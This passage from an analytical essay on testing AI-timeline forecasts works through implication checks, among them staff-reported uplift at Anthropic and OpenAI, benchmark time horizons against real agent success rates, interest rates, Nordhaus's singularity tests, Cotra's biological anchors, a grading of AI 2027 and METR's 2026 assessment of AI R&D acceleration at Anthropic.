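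Epoch AI reports that in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So the survey gives no reason to trust one group's dates over the other's. Epoch AI also points out that someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what AGI needs can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ in this way.

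A forecaster can still use her track record to correct her next forecast of the same kind. If she has underestimated benchmark scores three years in a row, she should raise her estimate for the fourth. To bring her AGI date forward, she needs an argument that the scores measure the missing abilities that were delaying AGI.

The forecasts about the wider economy are a reason for caution here. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The AI Digest group overestimated how much the public would worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when the figure was about 0.6%. Revenue is the exception, because customers paid for AI much sooner than even the enthusiasts had guessed. Someone forecasting when AI will transform the economy therefore has this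 early revenue as evidence, but has seen little change in output and jobs, which are larger measures.

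## Working out what else would have to be true

A forecast of AGI in 2030 can't be checked until 2030, but the assumptions behind it have other consequences, and some of those are visible now. If AI is about to transform the economy, something should already look different in the way AI companies treat their staff, or in the price of long-term loans. In an implication check, a forecaster derives something else that must be true if the forecast is right, and looks whether it is:

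1. Take the forecast, or one of the numbers that go into it.
2. Derive a consequence in a different domain, and write down every assumption the derivation uses.
3. Find data on that consequence which nobody used to build the forecast.
4. If the data and the consequence clash, work out which assumption probably failed.

The last step is the hardest, because a clash shows only that at least one assumption is wrong. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced two similar clashes that turned out to have different causes. Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and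 in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

Le Verrier's reasoning was equally good both times. He could tell the cases apart only by deriving a second consequence, that a telescope pointed at a certain part of the sky would show a planet. A forecaster who finds a clash can likewise look for a new consequence that depends on the assumption she suspects and not on the others.

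Passing a check may also provide little evidence for a worldview. Someone who expects AGI soon can infer that AI companies will buy huge numbers of chips, and they do. But they would also buy them if AI were merely a profitable product, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

### Would Anthropic rather lose 98% of its researchers?

Anthropic's staff have estimated their own labour uplift, one of the inputs to the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people using the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that.

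Tadepalli took 7x, a figure within that range that he had used in an earlier article, and asked what else it would imply. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a 7x labour uplift was enough to make overall AI progress about 1.6 times faster. This overall speed-up, called the AI-attributable acceleration, is smaller than the labour uplift because faster researchers still have to share limited computing power for their experiments. On reflection, Tadepalli decided that 7x was far too high. He calculated that if it were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, than lose its frontier models.

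To get from an uplift to a number of researchers, he needed an exchange rate between speed and headcount. Making one researcher seven times faster is worth more than hiring six others, because seven people duplicate some work and wait for one another. His results fit a rule in which making everyone m times faster is worth as much as multiplying the number of researchers by m², or the experimental computing power by about m^1.24. With m = 7, the company needs only this much of each to match what it could do without AI:

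researchers: 1/7² = 1/49, or 2%

computing power: 1/7^1.24, or 9%

Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement. Nobody seems to have asked them, but OpenAI had asked its own staff something similar. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company describes asking what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 101. Running the same rule backwards gives

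from headcount: (1/0.6)^(1/2) = 1.29

from computing power: (1/0.7)^(1/1.24) = 1.33

This is Tadepalli's figure of about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, it speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

The exchange rate is a guess about how research teams work, so it is worth changing to see whether the clash survives.

| Making everyone m times faster is worth multiplying headcount by | Researchers a company would give up if uplift is 7x | Uplift implied by giving up 40% of headcount |
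|---|---|---|
| m | 86% | 1.67x |
| m^1.5 | 95% | 1.41x |
| m² (fits Tadepalli's figures) | 98% | 1.29x |
| m³ | 99.7% | 1.19x |

The conflict appears in every row, so the exchange rate between people and speed is not its main cause. Even if extra people are as useful as extra speed, a company with a 7x uplift should be willing to give up 86% of its researchers, more than twice the share OpenAI's staff offered.

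### Which part of the comparison failed?

By Tadepalli's account, the two sets of answers also use different baselines. OpenAI's staff compared frontier agents with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, while Anthropic's staff compared their model with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made OpenAI's researchers 1.5 times faster, their total uplift would be 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2x. This narrows the gap considerably but can't close it, since GPT-5.2 would need to have made them more than five times faster for the total to reach 7x.

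Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better than OpenAI's, or its staff may use them better. The questions also differ in kind. OpenAI asked people to give up colleagues and computing power. They may be reluctant to do that even hypothetically, especially on behalf of a team, which would make their answers too low.

The polls at Anthropic have worse problems. People answered them by clicking emoji in Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the results as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up can't be taken as the company's. Tadepalli suspects that the wording also pushed the answers up, since someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say 1,100% more productive. He wrote his own review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would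 have taken him a full working week without AI, which is a 5x uplift, but only on that one piece of work.

Suppose AI makes a quarter of a researcher's work 12 times faster and doesn't affect the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 75 + 25/12, or about 77 hours, so her overall uplift is 1.3x. She could truthfully report 12x in Anthropic's poll, if she was thinking of the tasks she uses AI for, and 1.3x, the median answer, in OpenAI's survey.

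In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Giving every researcher an engineer roughly doubles a team, which by Tadepalli's conversion is equivalent to a 1.4x uplift. If an engineer is as useful to these researchers as another researcher, nearly all of them thought the newest model gave them at least a 1.4x uplift over a 2024 model. The poll gives no upper bound, so it is consistent with both 2x and 7x.

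The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's staff reported how much AI helps on the tasks where it helps most, and readers mistook this for the uplift on their whole job. The OpenAI survey can't show that Anthropic's real uplift is 1.3x, and Tadepalli expects it to be somewhat higher. To find out, one could ask researchers at both companies the same question about their uplift compared with using no AI, and time some of them on randomly chosen tasks with and without AI.

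Tadepalli derived two further consequences. If AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic should have given them more computing power for experiments, because each experiment would be worth more. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing power speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no change in uplift. A large uplift therefore implies that extra computing power also sped up progress, so AI's help with labour explains less of the acceleration.

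The other consequence is that, if a company's own AI largely determines how fast it improves, companies with weaker internal models should fall further behind. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a serious rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. Then it released models that did very well on benchmarks and closed most of the visible gap within about six months. Tadepalli sees this as evidence against AI uplift being decisive today, although he accepts that the gap between unreleased models may still be wide.

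### Do benchmark time horizons appear in real work?

METR measures time horizons with a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. If the horizons also describe ordinary work, agents inside AI companies should be finishing tasks of about the same length. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on their own researchers' use of AI.

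He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks that would take about nine. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and for faults in the tools the agents use.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, he started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Applied to recent models, this rule gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the real one, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times longer than the real one. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

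A gap of 33x is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, real work lags the benchmarks by about 20 months, and a forecaster who assumed no gap should make her forecast that much later. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected a gap, so they had already made part of this correction.

The conversion from index points to hours may be the problem, since it extends a pattern to models that METR had not measured. The last horizon METR measured directly in Naam's comparison was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That older model's horizon is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

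METR also times its tasks with people who are generally skilled but new to the problem. Naam reports an estimate that an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer nine hours may take an expert one. OpenAI's researchers are mostly experts in what they do, so this difference could reduce Naam's 33x to about 3x without anyone having made a mistake.

### Is the gap growing?

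Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If so, the 20-month correction has to grow over time, and forecasts that extend the benchmark trend will be increasingly too early.

His result depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI published success rates for two task lengths in March and October. A standard S-shaped curve through each pair of points gives a rough horizon for any success rate.

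| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. These figures are crude, especially for the 80% horizon, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But they show how someone could find either rapid progress or very little at the same company, depending on which horizon they use.

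Impossible requests could produce this pattern. If 15% of what researchers ask for can't be done, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time, and to reach 80% overall it must succeed on 94% of the rest. A much better agent would then do far better on long tasks, but its 80% horizon would hardly move. Naam adjusted for this, so the accuracy of the estimated growth in the gap depends a good deal on whether he adjusted by the right amount.

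The comparison is also complicated because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they used to delegate only easy tasks and now try harder ones, the figures understate progress. By mid-October more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and someone with many agents can let several fail. If researchers have instead learned which tasks agents do badly and stopped delegating them, the figures overstate progress. OpenAI could settle this by giving every new model the same sample of real requests.

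The averages also cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A success doesn't always mean the agent worked alone, either. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026).

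These success rates give a second check on the 7x uplift. Suppose all of a researcher's work came in tasks of two to four hours, agents did 46% of them without taking any of her time, and she did the rest by hand. She would work about 1.9 times faster (1/0.54). To reach 7x, the agents would have to succeed on 86% of tasks, which is higher than their success rate even at monitoring training runs. The true uplift could be higher than this estimate, because an agent that fails may still do most of a task, and METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. But the estimate doesn't rely on the hypothetical trades in OpenAI's survey, and it suggests an uplift nearer 2x than 7x.

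Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job someone could hand to an agent. It is weaker evidence about timelines because, by OpenAI's own figures, agents' chance of finishing a two-to-four-hour task doubled in seven months.

### What interest rates should look like

The first two cases used data that a few AI companies chose to release. Financial markets offer data that nobody in AI controls. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued for using this data in a 2023 forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, and developed the argument in a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know.

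Their argument uses a standard rule from economics:

r = p + g/s

The real interest rate, r, is the interest rate minus inflation. Time preference, p, is how much people discount the future merely because it is later. Expected consumption growth is g, and s measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. With p at 1% and s at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

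People save mainly to have more when they need it. Someone who expects to be 30% richer next year has little reason to save this year and good reason to borrow. If everyone expects that, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise until some people are willing to lend. With s at 1, a dollar is worth 1/1.3 as much to someone after her consumption rises by 30%, so she needs $1.30 next year, plus 1% for waiting, to lend a dollar now.

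Fear of extinction also raises real interest rates. A loan is worthless to a lender who doesn't survive to collect it, so a yearly risk of extinction adds to p. With a 10% yearly risk and ordinary growth, the rule gives a rate of 13%. Forecasters should therefore expect high real interest rates whether they think AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone, as long as investors agree with them. This makes interest rates a better test than share prices. Fast growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would end them.

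The rule is useful only if expected growth affects interest rates in practice, which some earlier researchers doubted. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested this with inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation in many countries, and found that higher expected growth does raise long-term real rates.

Real interest rates have stayed ordinary. In late 2025, ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded a little under 2%, and 30-year ones yielded about 2.5%. The title of the 2023 post gives its conclusion, that markets are not expecting transformative AI, safe or otherwise, within 30 years.

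That goes too far if it means investors give it no chance. The table applies the rule to an investor who thinks growth may jump from 2% to 30%, and shows the interest rate at which she would hold a bond.

| Her probability of the jump | 10-year bond, jump after 2 years | 30-year bond, jump after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
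| 100% | 25.4% | 21.7% |

The rates rise slowly at first because a bond is most valuable to her if growth stays ordinary and she needs the money. A 10% chance of explosive growth after ten years adds only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate, and changes in central-bank policy or government borrowing can easily move it by that much. The ten-year yield rose by about three points between the end of 2021 and late 2023, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. Ordinary interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't put the chance of explosive growth soon anywhere near 50%, but we can't tell from them whether investors put it at 2% or 10%.

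### How bond prices moved when companies released new models

One way around this problem is to study how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than the level of rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) does this for US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release convinced investors that explosive growth or catastrophe was closer, long-term yields should have risen.

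Yields fell on average for ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and company bonds. The fall was largest for long-term bonds and lasted for weeks. In the standard model, this means either that investors lowered their forecasts of growth or that they became less worried, or less hopeful, about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign that a change in investors' uncertainty about growth caused the fall.

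An event study measures surprise, so a new model's release would lower investors' hopes if they had expected even more from it, even though AI had improved. There were also few major releases in two years, and other news arrived in the same weeks.

The rule itself may be the step that fails. It treats the whole economy as one person who gets all the growth. Suppose most savers expect AI to enrich its owners and threaten savers' jobs. They would save more, and interest rates would fall even though savers expected a transformation. A fall in yields after an AI release is about as consistent with this explanation as with indifference to AI. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what savers expect to happen to their own incomes, which they could learn through surveys.

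### Perhaps the markets are wrong

Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 can also accept the rule and say that investors haven't noticed. Markets have reacted slowly before. US share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China closed off Wuhan to contain a new coronavirus, and then fell by about a third in five weeks.

The usual answer is that anyone who knows a price is wrong can make money by trading on it, and that this trading will correct the price. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2.5% to 5%, its price falls by 53%, so an investor who had bet against such bonds would make a large profit. She can make this profit before AGI arrives if other investors come to share her view by then.

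That condition is the weak point in the argument. If other investors change their minds only a few weeks before AI transforms the economy, she has to pay for her bet for years, and she may give up or run out of money. If the transformation kills everyone, or makes everyone so rich that money hardly matters, the profit is worth little to her. She could spend more now instead of saving, but one person's extra spending doesn't change the price of government bonds. Markets are probably least accurate about events that have never happened, which few investors have studied and nobody has grown rich by predicting.

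The weight ordinary interest rates deserve therefore depends on how likely investors would be to notice if AGI were near. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within five years a 50% chance, and thinks there is a 98% chance that rates would look ordinary if AGI weren't near. If she thinks investors would have a 30% chance of noticing that AGI was near, ordinary rates have a Bayes factor of 0.70/0.98 and lower her forecast to 42%. If she thinks they would have a 90% chance, the factor is 0.10/0.98 and her forecast falls to 9%.

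Accepting the second figure requires a lot of faith in bond traders. Superforecasters and AI specialists badly underestimated AI companies' revenue even though they were following AI closely, which most holders of government bonds don't do. But a forecaster who dismisses the markets should say what would make her take them seriously. If she would cite a sharp rise in real yields as support for her early date, she has to count the absence of such a rise as evidence against that date.

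### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computers were leading towards a point after which growth would accelerate sharply. He derived several trends that should appear in economic statistics as that point came closer.

Some of his tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, companies will use more computing and less labour as computing gets cheaper. The share of income that goes to the owners of machines should rise towards 100%, the stock of machines should grow faster than output, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

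Other conditions concern what people buy. Suppose information products make up 5% of spending and their output grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The whole economy then grows by 2.4%. If the share of information products rose to 50%, growth would be 6%. But when a product gets cheaper, its share of spending rises only if people buy enough more of it to outweigh the lower price. Families didn't do this with food, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it as farms became vastly more productive.

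Most of the tests came out negative. For example, productivity had grown more slowly since the mid-2000s, when its growth should have sped up if a singularity were near. A few trends pointed towards a singularity, such as the rising share of income going to capital, but they were so slow that extending them put the event on the order of a century away. If capital's share started at 40% and rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take 100 years to reach 90%. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

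These results are good evidence against the scenario Nordhaus tested, in which ordinary computers gradually take over the economy. They are much weaker evidence against the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who forecasts that doesn't have to believe that computers raised productivity in 2010, because in her view the important machines did not exist yet. Her worldview and her opponent's both predicted these statistics, so for her the Bayes factor between them is near 1.

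Even a gradual singularity would be hard to detect far in advance. In the growth equation with b at 0.5, growth that starts at 3% rises only to 3.5% after ten years. An ordinary boom or recession would hide a change of that size.

Repeating Nordhaus's tests would be more informative now than when he wrote, because forecasters with early dates expect AI to replace skilled labour within a few years. So far, AI has had little visible effect on GDP or employment, as his tests would have led people to expect. A forecaster who thinks AI will transform the economy by 2030 should write down when she expects productivity growth and capital's share of income to start rising, and by how much. If she expects neither to rise until the transformation has begun, his tests can't count for or against her forecast.

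## Testing a model against what happens

A predictive check compares what a model made likely with what people then observed. A forecaster can let other people check her model by writing down what it predicts will happen before its final date, such as next year's benchmark scores, the speed of AI research, or when productivity growth should start to rise. These checks can expose a bad model years before the date it forecasts, even when nobody has a better one.

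### Would the data be strange if the model were true?

In a 1980 paper on scientific modelling, the statistician George Box separated two jobs, estimation and criticism. Someone doing estimation takes the model for granted and asks which of its settings fit the data best. Bayes' rule does this well. Someone doing criticism asks whether the model as a whole could plausibly have produced such data. In modern practice, she would do it by simulation:

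1. Draw settings for the model at random, according to how likely she thought each one was before seeing the data.
2. Generate a result with those settings, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Count how many simulated results are at least as improbable, under the model, as the real one.
4. If very few are, suspect the model.

The coin forecaster who allowed only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads would have failed this check. Her simulated totals for 10,000 tosses would cluster around 4,000 and 6,000 heads, far from the real total of 5,050.

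The wording of the third step matters. If she had asked only whether the real total was too high or too low, she would have noticed nothing, because about half of her simulated totals would be above 5,050 and the rest below.

She also has to choose which feature of the data to check. Any exact sequence of 100 tosses has a chance of about one in 10^30, even if the model is perfect, so its low probability isn't evidence against the model. But if the number of heads was very unlikely under the model, that is evidence against it.

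Gelman and Shalizi (2013) prefer to fit the model to the data, simulate data from the fitted model, and check whether the real data stand out from the simulations. Suppose someone fits a constant doubling time to METR's time horizons. If the real doublings speed up more than they do in 99% of the simulated histories, the doubling time probably isn't constant. This version of the check is more lenient than a test on fresh data, because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it.

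Some Bayesians object that improbable data don't justify dropping a model until someone proposes a rival under which the data are more probable. Gelman and Shalizi answer that updating only moves probability among the possibilities a scientist has already listed, and the best model is usually not on her list. After a failed check, she should extend the list, and the failure often shows which part of the model to change. Both sides have a point, since a failed check alone can't give her a new forecast but does give her good reason to stop relying on the old one.

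A single surprise can also be bad luck. A forecaster who tracks 20 independent quantities has a 56% chance of seeing at least one land in the top 4% of its predicted distribution, even if her model is perfect. And a vague model is hard to test. If she predicts only that AI research will run at between one and ten times its old speed, almost any measurement will fit her prediction.

### Biological anchors

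Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known timeline model of the early 2020s. Her 2020 draft report used biology to estimate how much computation training transformative AI would take, and then estimated when someone could afford that much.

- She began with the requirement, assuming the algorithms of 2020. Her lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 operations. Her highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41. Most of her probability went to estimates in between, for a neural network about as powerful as a brain that researchers train in the usual way.
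- She lowered the requirement over time, because better algorithms do more with the same computation. She assumed it would halve every two to three years.
- She then projected what the largest project could buy, as computing got cheaper and companies spent more.

She estimated the chance of transformative AI by a given year as roughly the chance that the requirement could be met by then. Her median was around 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036.

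In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky called this approach a trick that never works. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs tells you almost nothing about how much the other needs, and that adding a wide margin of error to an irrelevant number doesn't make the number relevant. Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also expected the first AGI to use algorithms nobody knew in 2020, so a calculation based on 2020's algorithms would be out of date before it mattered. Holden Karnofsky replied that the model was still useful as a loose guide to which decades were plausible.

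In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 to about 35%. One of her reasons was that she now thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, since it could soon produce the other capabilities needed.

Her median of 2050 is still untested, but her inputs could be tested much sooner. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. In a later retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blamed most of the error on her estimate of algorithmic progress, but credited her with seeing early how far added computing power would take the field.

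A simplified version of her calculation shows how much this one input matters. Suppose training takes 10^34 operations with 2020's algorithms, and the largest project in 2020 could afford 10^24. Suppose also that the price of computing halves every two and a half years and spending doubles every two years.

| Computation needed halves every | The gap shrinks each year by a factor of | Date when the largest project can afford it |
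|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2.5 | About 2046 |
| 8 months | 5.3 | About 2034 |

The error is therefore mostly separate from Yudkowsky's main objection, which would have applied even if every trend in the model had been right. He came closer to identifying the error when he said that new algorithms would change the compute requirement. Someone checking the model in 2022 or 2023 could have compared the assumed rate of algorithmic progress with the measured one and moved the date about a decade earlier, without settling whether brains are a good guide to AI.

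### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was easier to check because it forecast the next few years month by month. In early 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated how fast real events were moving relative to the scenario. If progress that takes nine months in the scenario takes 12 months in reality, the real pace is 75% of the scenario's.

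Their estimate for the measurable predictions was about 65%. For instance, in the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best actual score at the end of that year was 80.9%. The group later estimated 75%, and then 70–90%.

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75% it would arrive around November 2027, and at 90% around June 2027.

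A single story such as *AI 2027* can't pass or fail a predictive check the way a probability distribution can, since nobody expects every detail to come true. The better test is to compare the actual pace of progress with what its authors forecast. In April 2025, Lifland, one of those authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder. Reaching it in mid-2030 would mean progress at only 37% of the scenario's pace. The estimate of 65% therefore meant that progress was slower than in the scenario but much faster than Lifland had expected. Newspaper readers who saw only that *AI 2027* was "behind schedule" would have wrongly concluded that progress was slower than he expected.

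The authors graded their own work, and an average across benchmarks, revenue and other measures can hide what matters most, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario's dramatic events depend on that speed-up. The world could lag behind the scenario on every benchmark in 2025 and still be ahead on the speed-up. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that it was ahead, by five months on its reading of METR's findings.

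### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use, including data on unreleased models. METR's only payment was free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

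METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

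Other ways of measuring give other answers.

| Acceleration | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | The index, with models from all developers | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.7x | The index, in Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 | Infobae |
| 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) | The index, with newer unreleased Anthropic models added | Infobae |
| 1.1–2.9x | The index, across different ways of analysing it | Bot Mutiny |
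| About 2x (1.3–3x plausible) | METR's judgement from all its evidence | METR |

METR offered two explanations for the low figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index may overstate progress on messier work, because it covers tasks that are easy to score.

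The unreleased models can also help show whether progress jumped once or has sped up lastingly. The two can look the same at first but lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year and then rises 28 in one year. The next year should bring 14 points if the extra 14 came from a single jump, but 28 if the pace has doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one big jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the newer internal models rule out the single jump, but outsiders can't examine those models.

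METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers saw "signs of life".

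METR also saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident, and it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as more information came in.

### How much to trust evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had that evidence and were still unsure how to fit it together.

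Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

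Anthropic's own published account had been more cautious than METR's, though one might suspect the company of wanting to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the new report as showing that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" described in its safety policy.

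Deliberate exaggeration therefore seems unlikely. An honest mistake shared by METR and Anthropic is harder to rule out, because METR took its figures from Anthropic's data and relied on Anthropic's experts to explain them. Bot Mutiny mentions two further limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving models and making them safe. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

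### How surprised was the model?

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the speed-up that AI causes, because that is what their model predicts. They read METR's figures as implying 1.7x. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 also gives 1.7x, but as an estimate of the whole acceleration.

A rough way to get METR's number is to treat the causes as factors that multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The result depends on both of METR's judgements.

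| Total acceleration | AI's part if it caused 80% | AI's part if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.23x | 1.14x |
| 1.4x | 1.31x | 1.18x |
| 2x | 1.74x | 1.41x |
| 3x | 2.41x | 1.73x |

Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its model under each author's settings. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the fastest progress, the model's probability of at least 1.7x in November 2026 was below 4%. This was a predictive check on new data, and the quantity was central to the model, so a search through many minor predictions can't explain the surprise.

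Others besides the AI Futures Project were surprised. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt had already written, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work at four times their normal speed. He thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful.

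To turn the surprise into a new level of trust, a forecaster needs a rival model after all. Suppose she trusted her model at 80% and gave 20% to a rival. Her model gave the result a 4% chance, and the rival gave it 20%. Then

trust = (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.032 / 0.072 = 44%

That calculation treats 1.7x as a fact, but it is only METR's very rough estimate. Suppose METR's method would give a figure of 1.7x or more 90% of the time when the true figure is that high, and 10% of the time when it isn't. Because some reports would be mistaken, the chance that METR would report such a figure is 13% under her model and 26% under the rival. Her trust therefore falls only to 67%.

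If she trusted her model completely, she would conclude that METR had probably made a mistake, because only 27% of such reports would be true. That position is coherent but risky in this case, because the method she would be doubting rests on 11 weeks of inside access, and her model had already been wrong once about how much AI speeds up research.

### From 1.7x to February 2027

Lifland and colleagues responded to the failed prediction in two ways. They extended several recent trends without the full model, and they kept the model but discarded the simulations that disagreed with METR.

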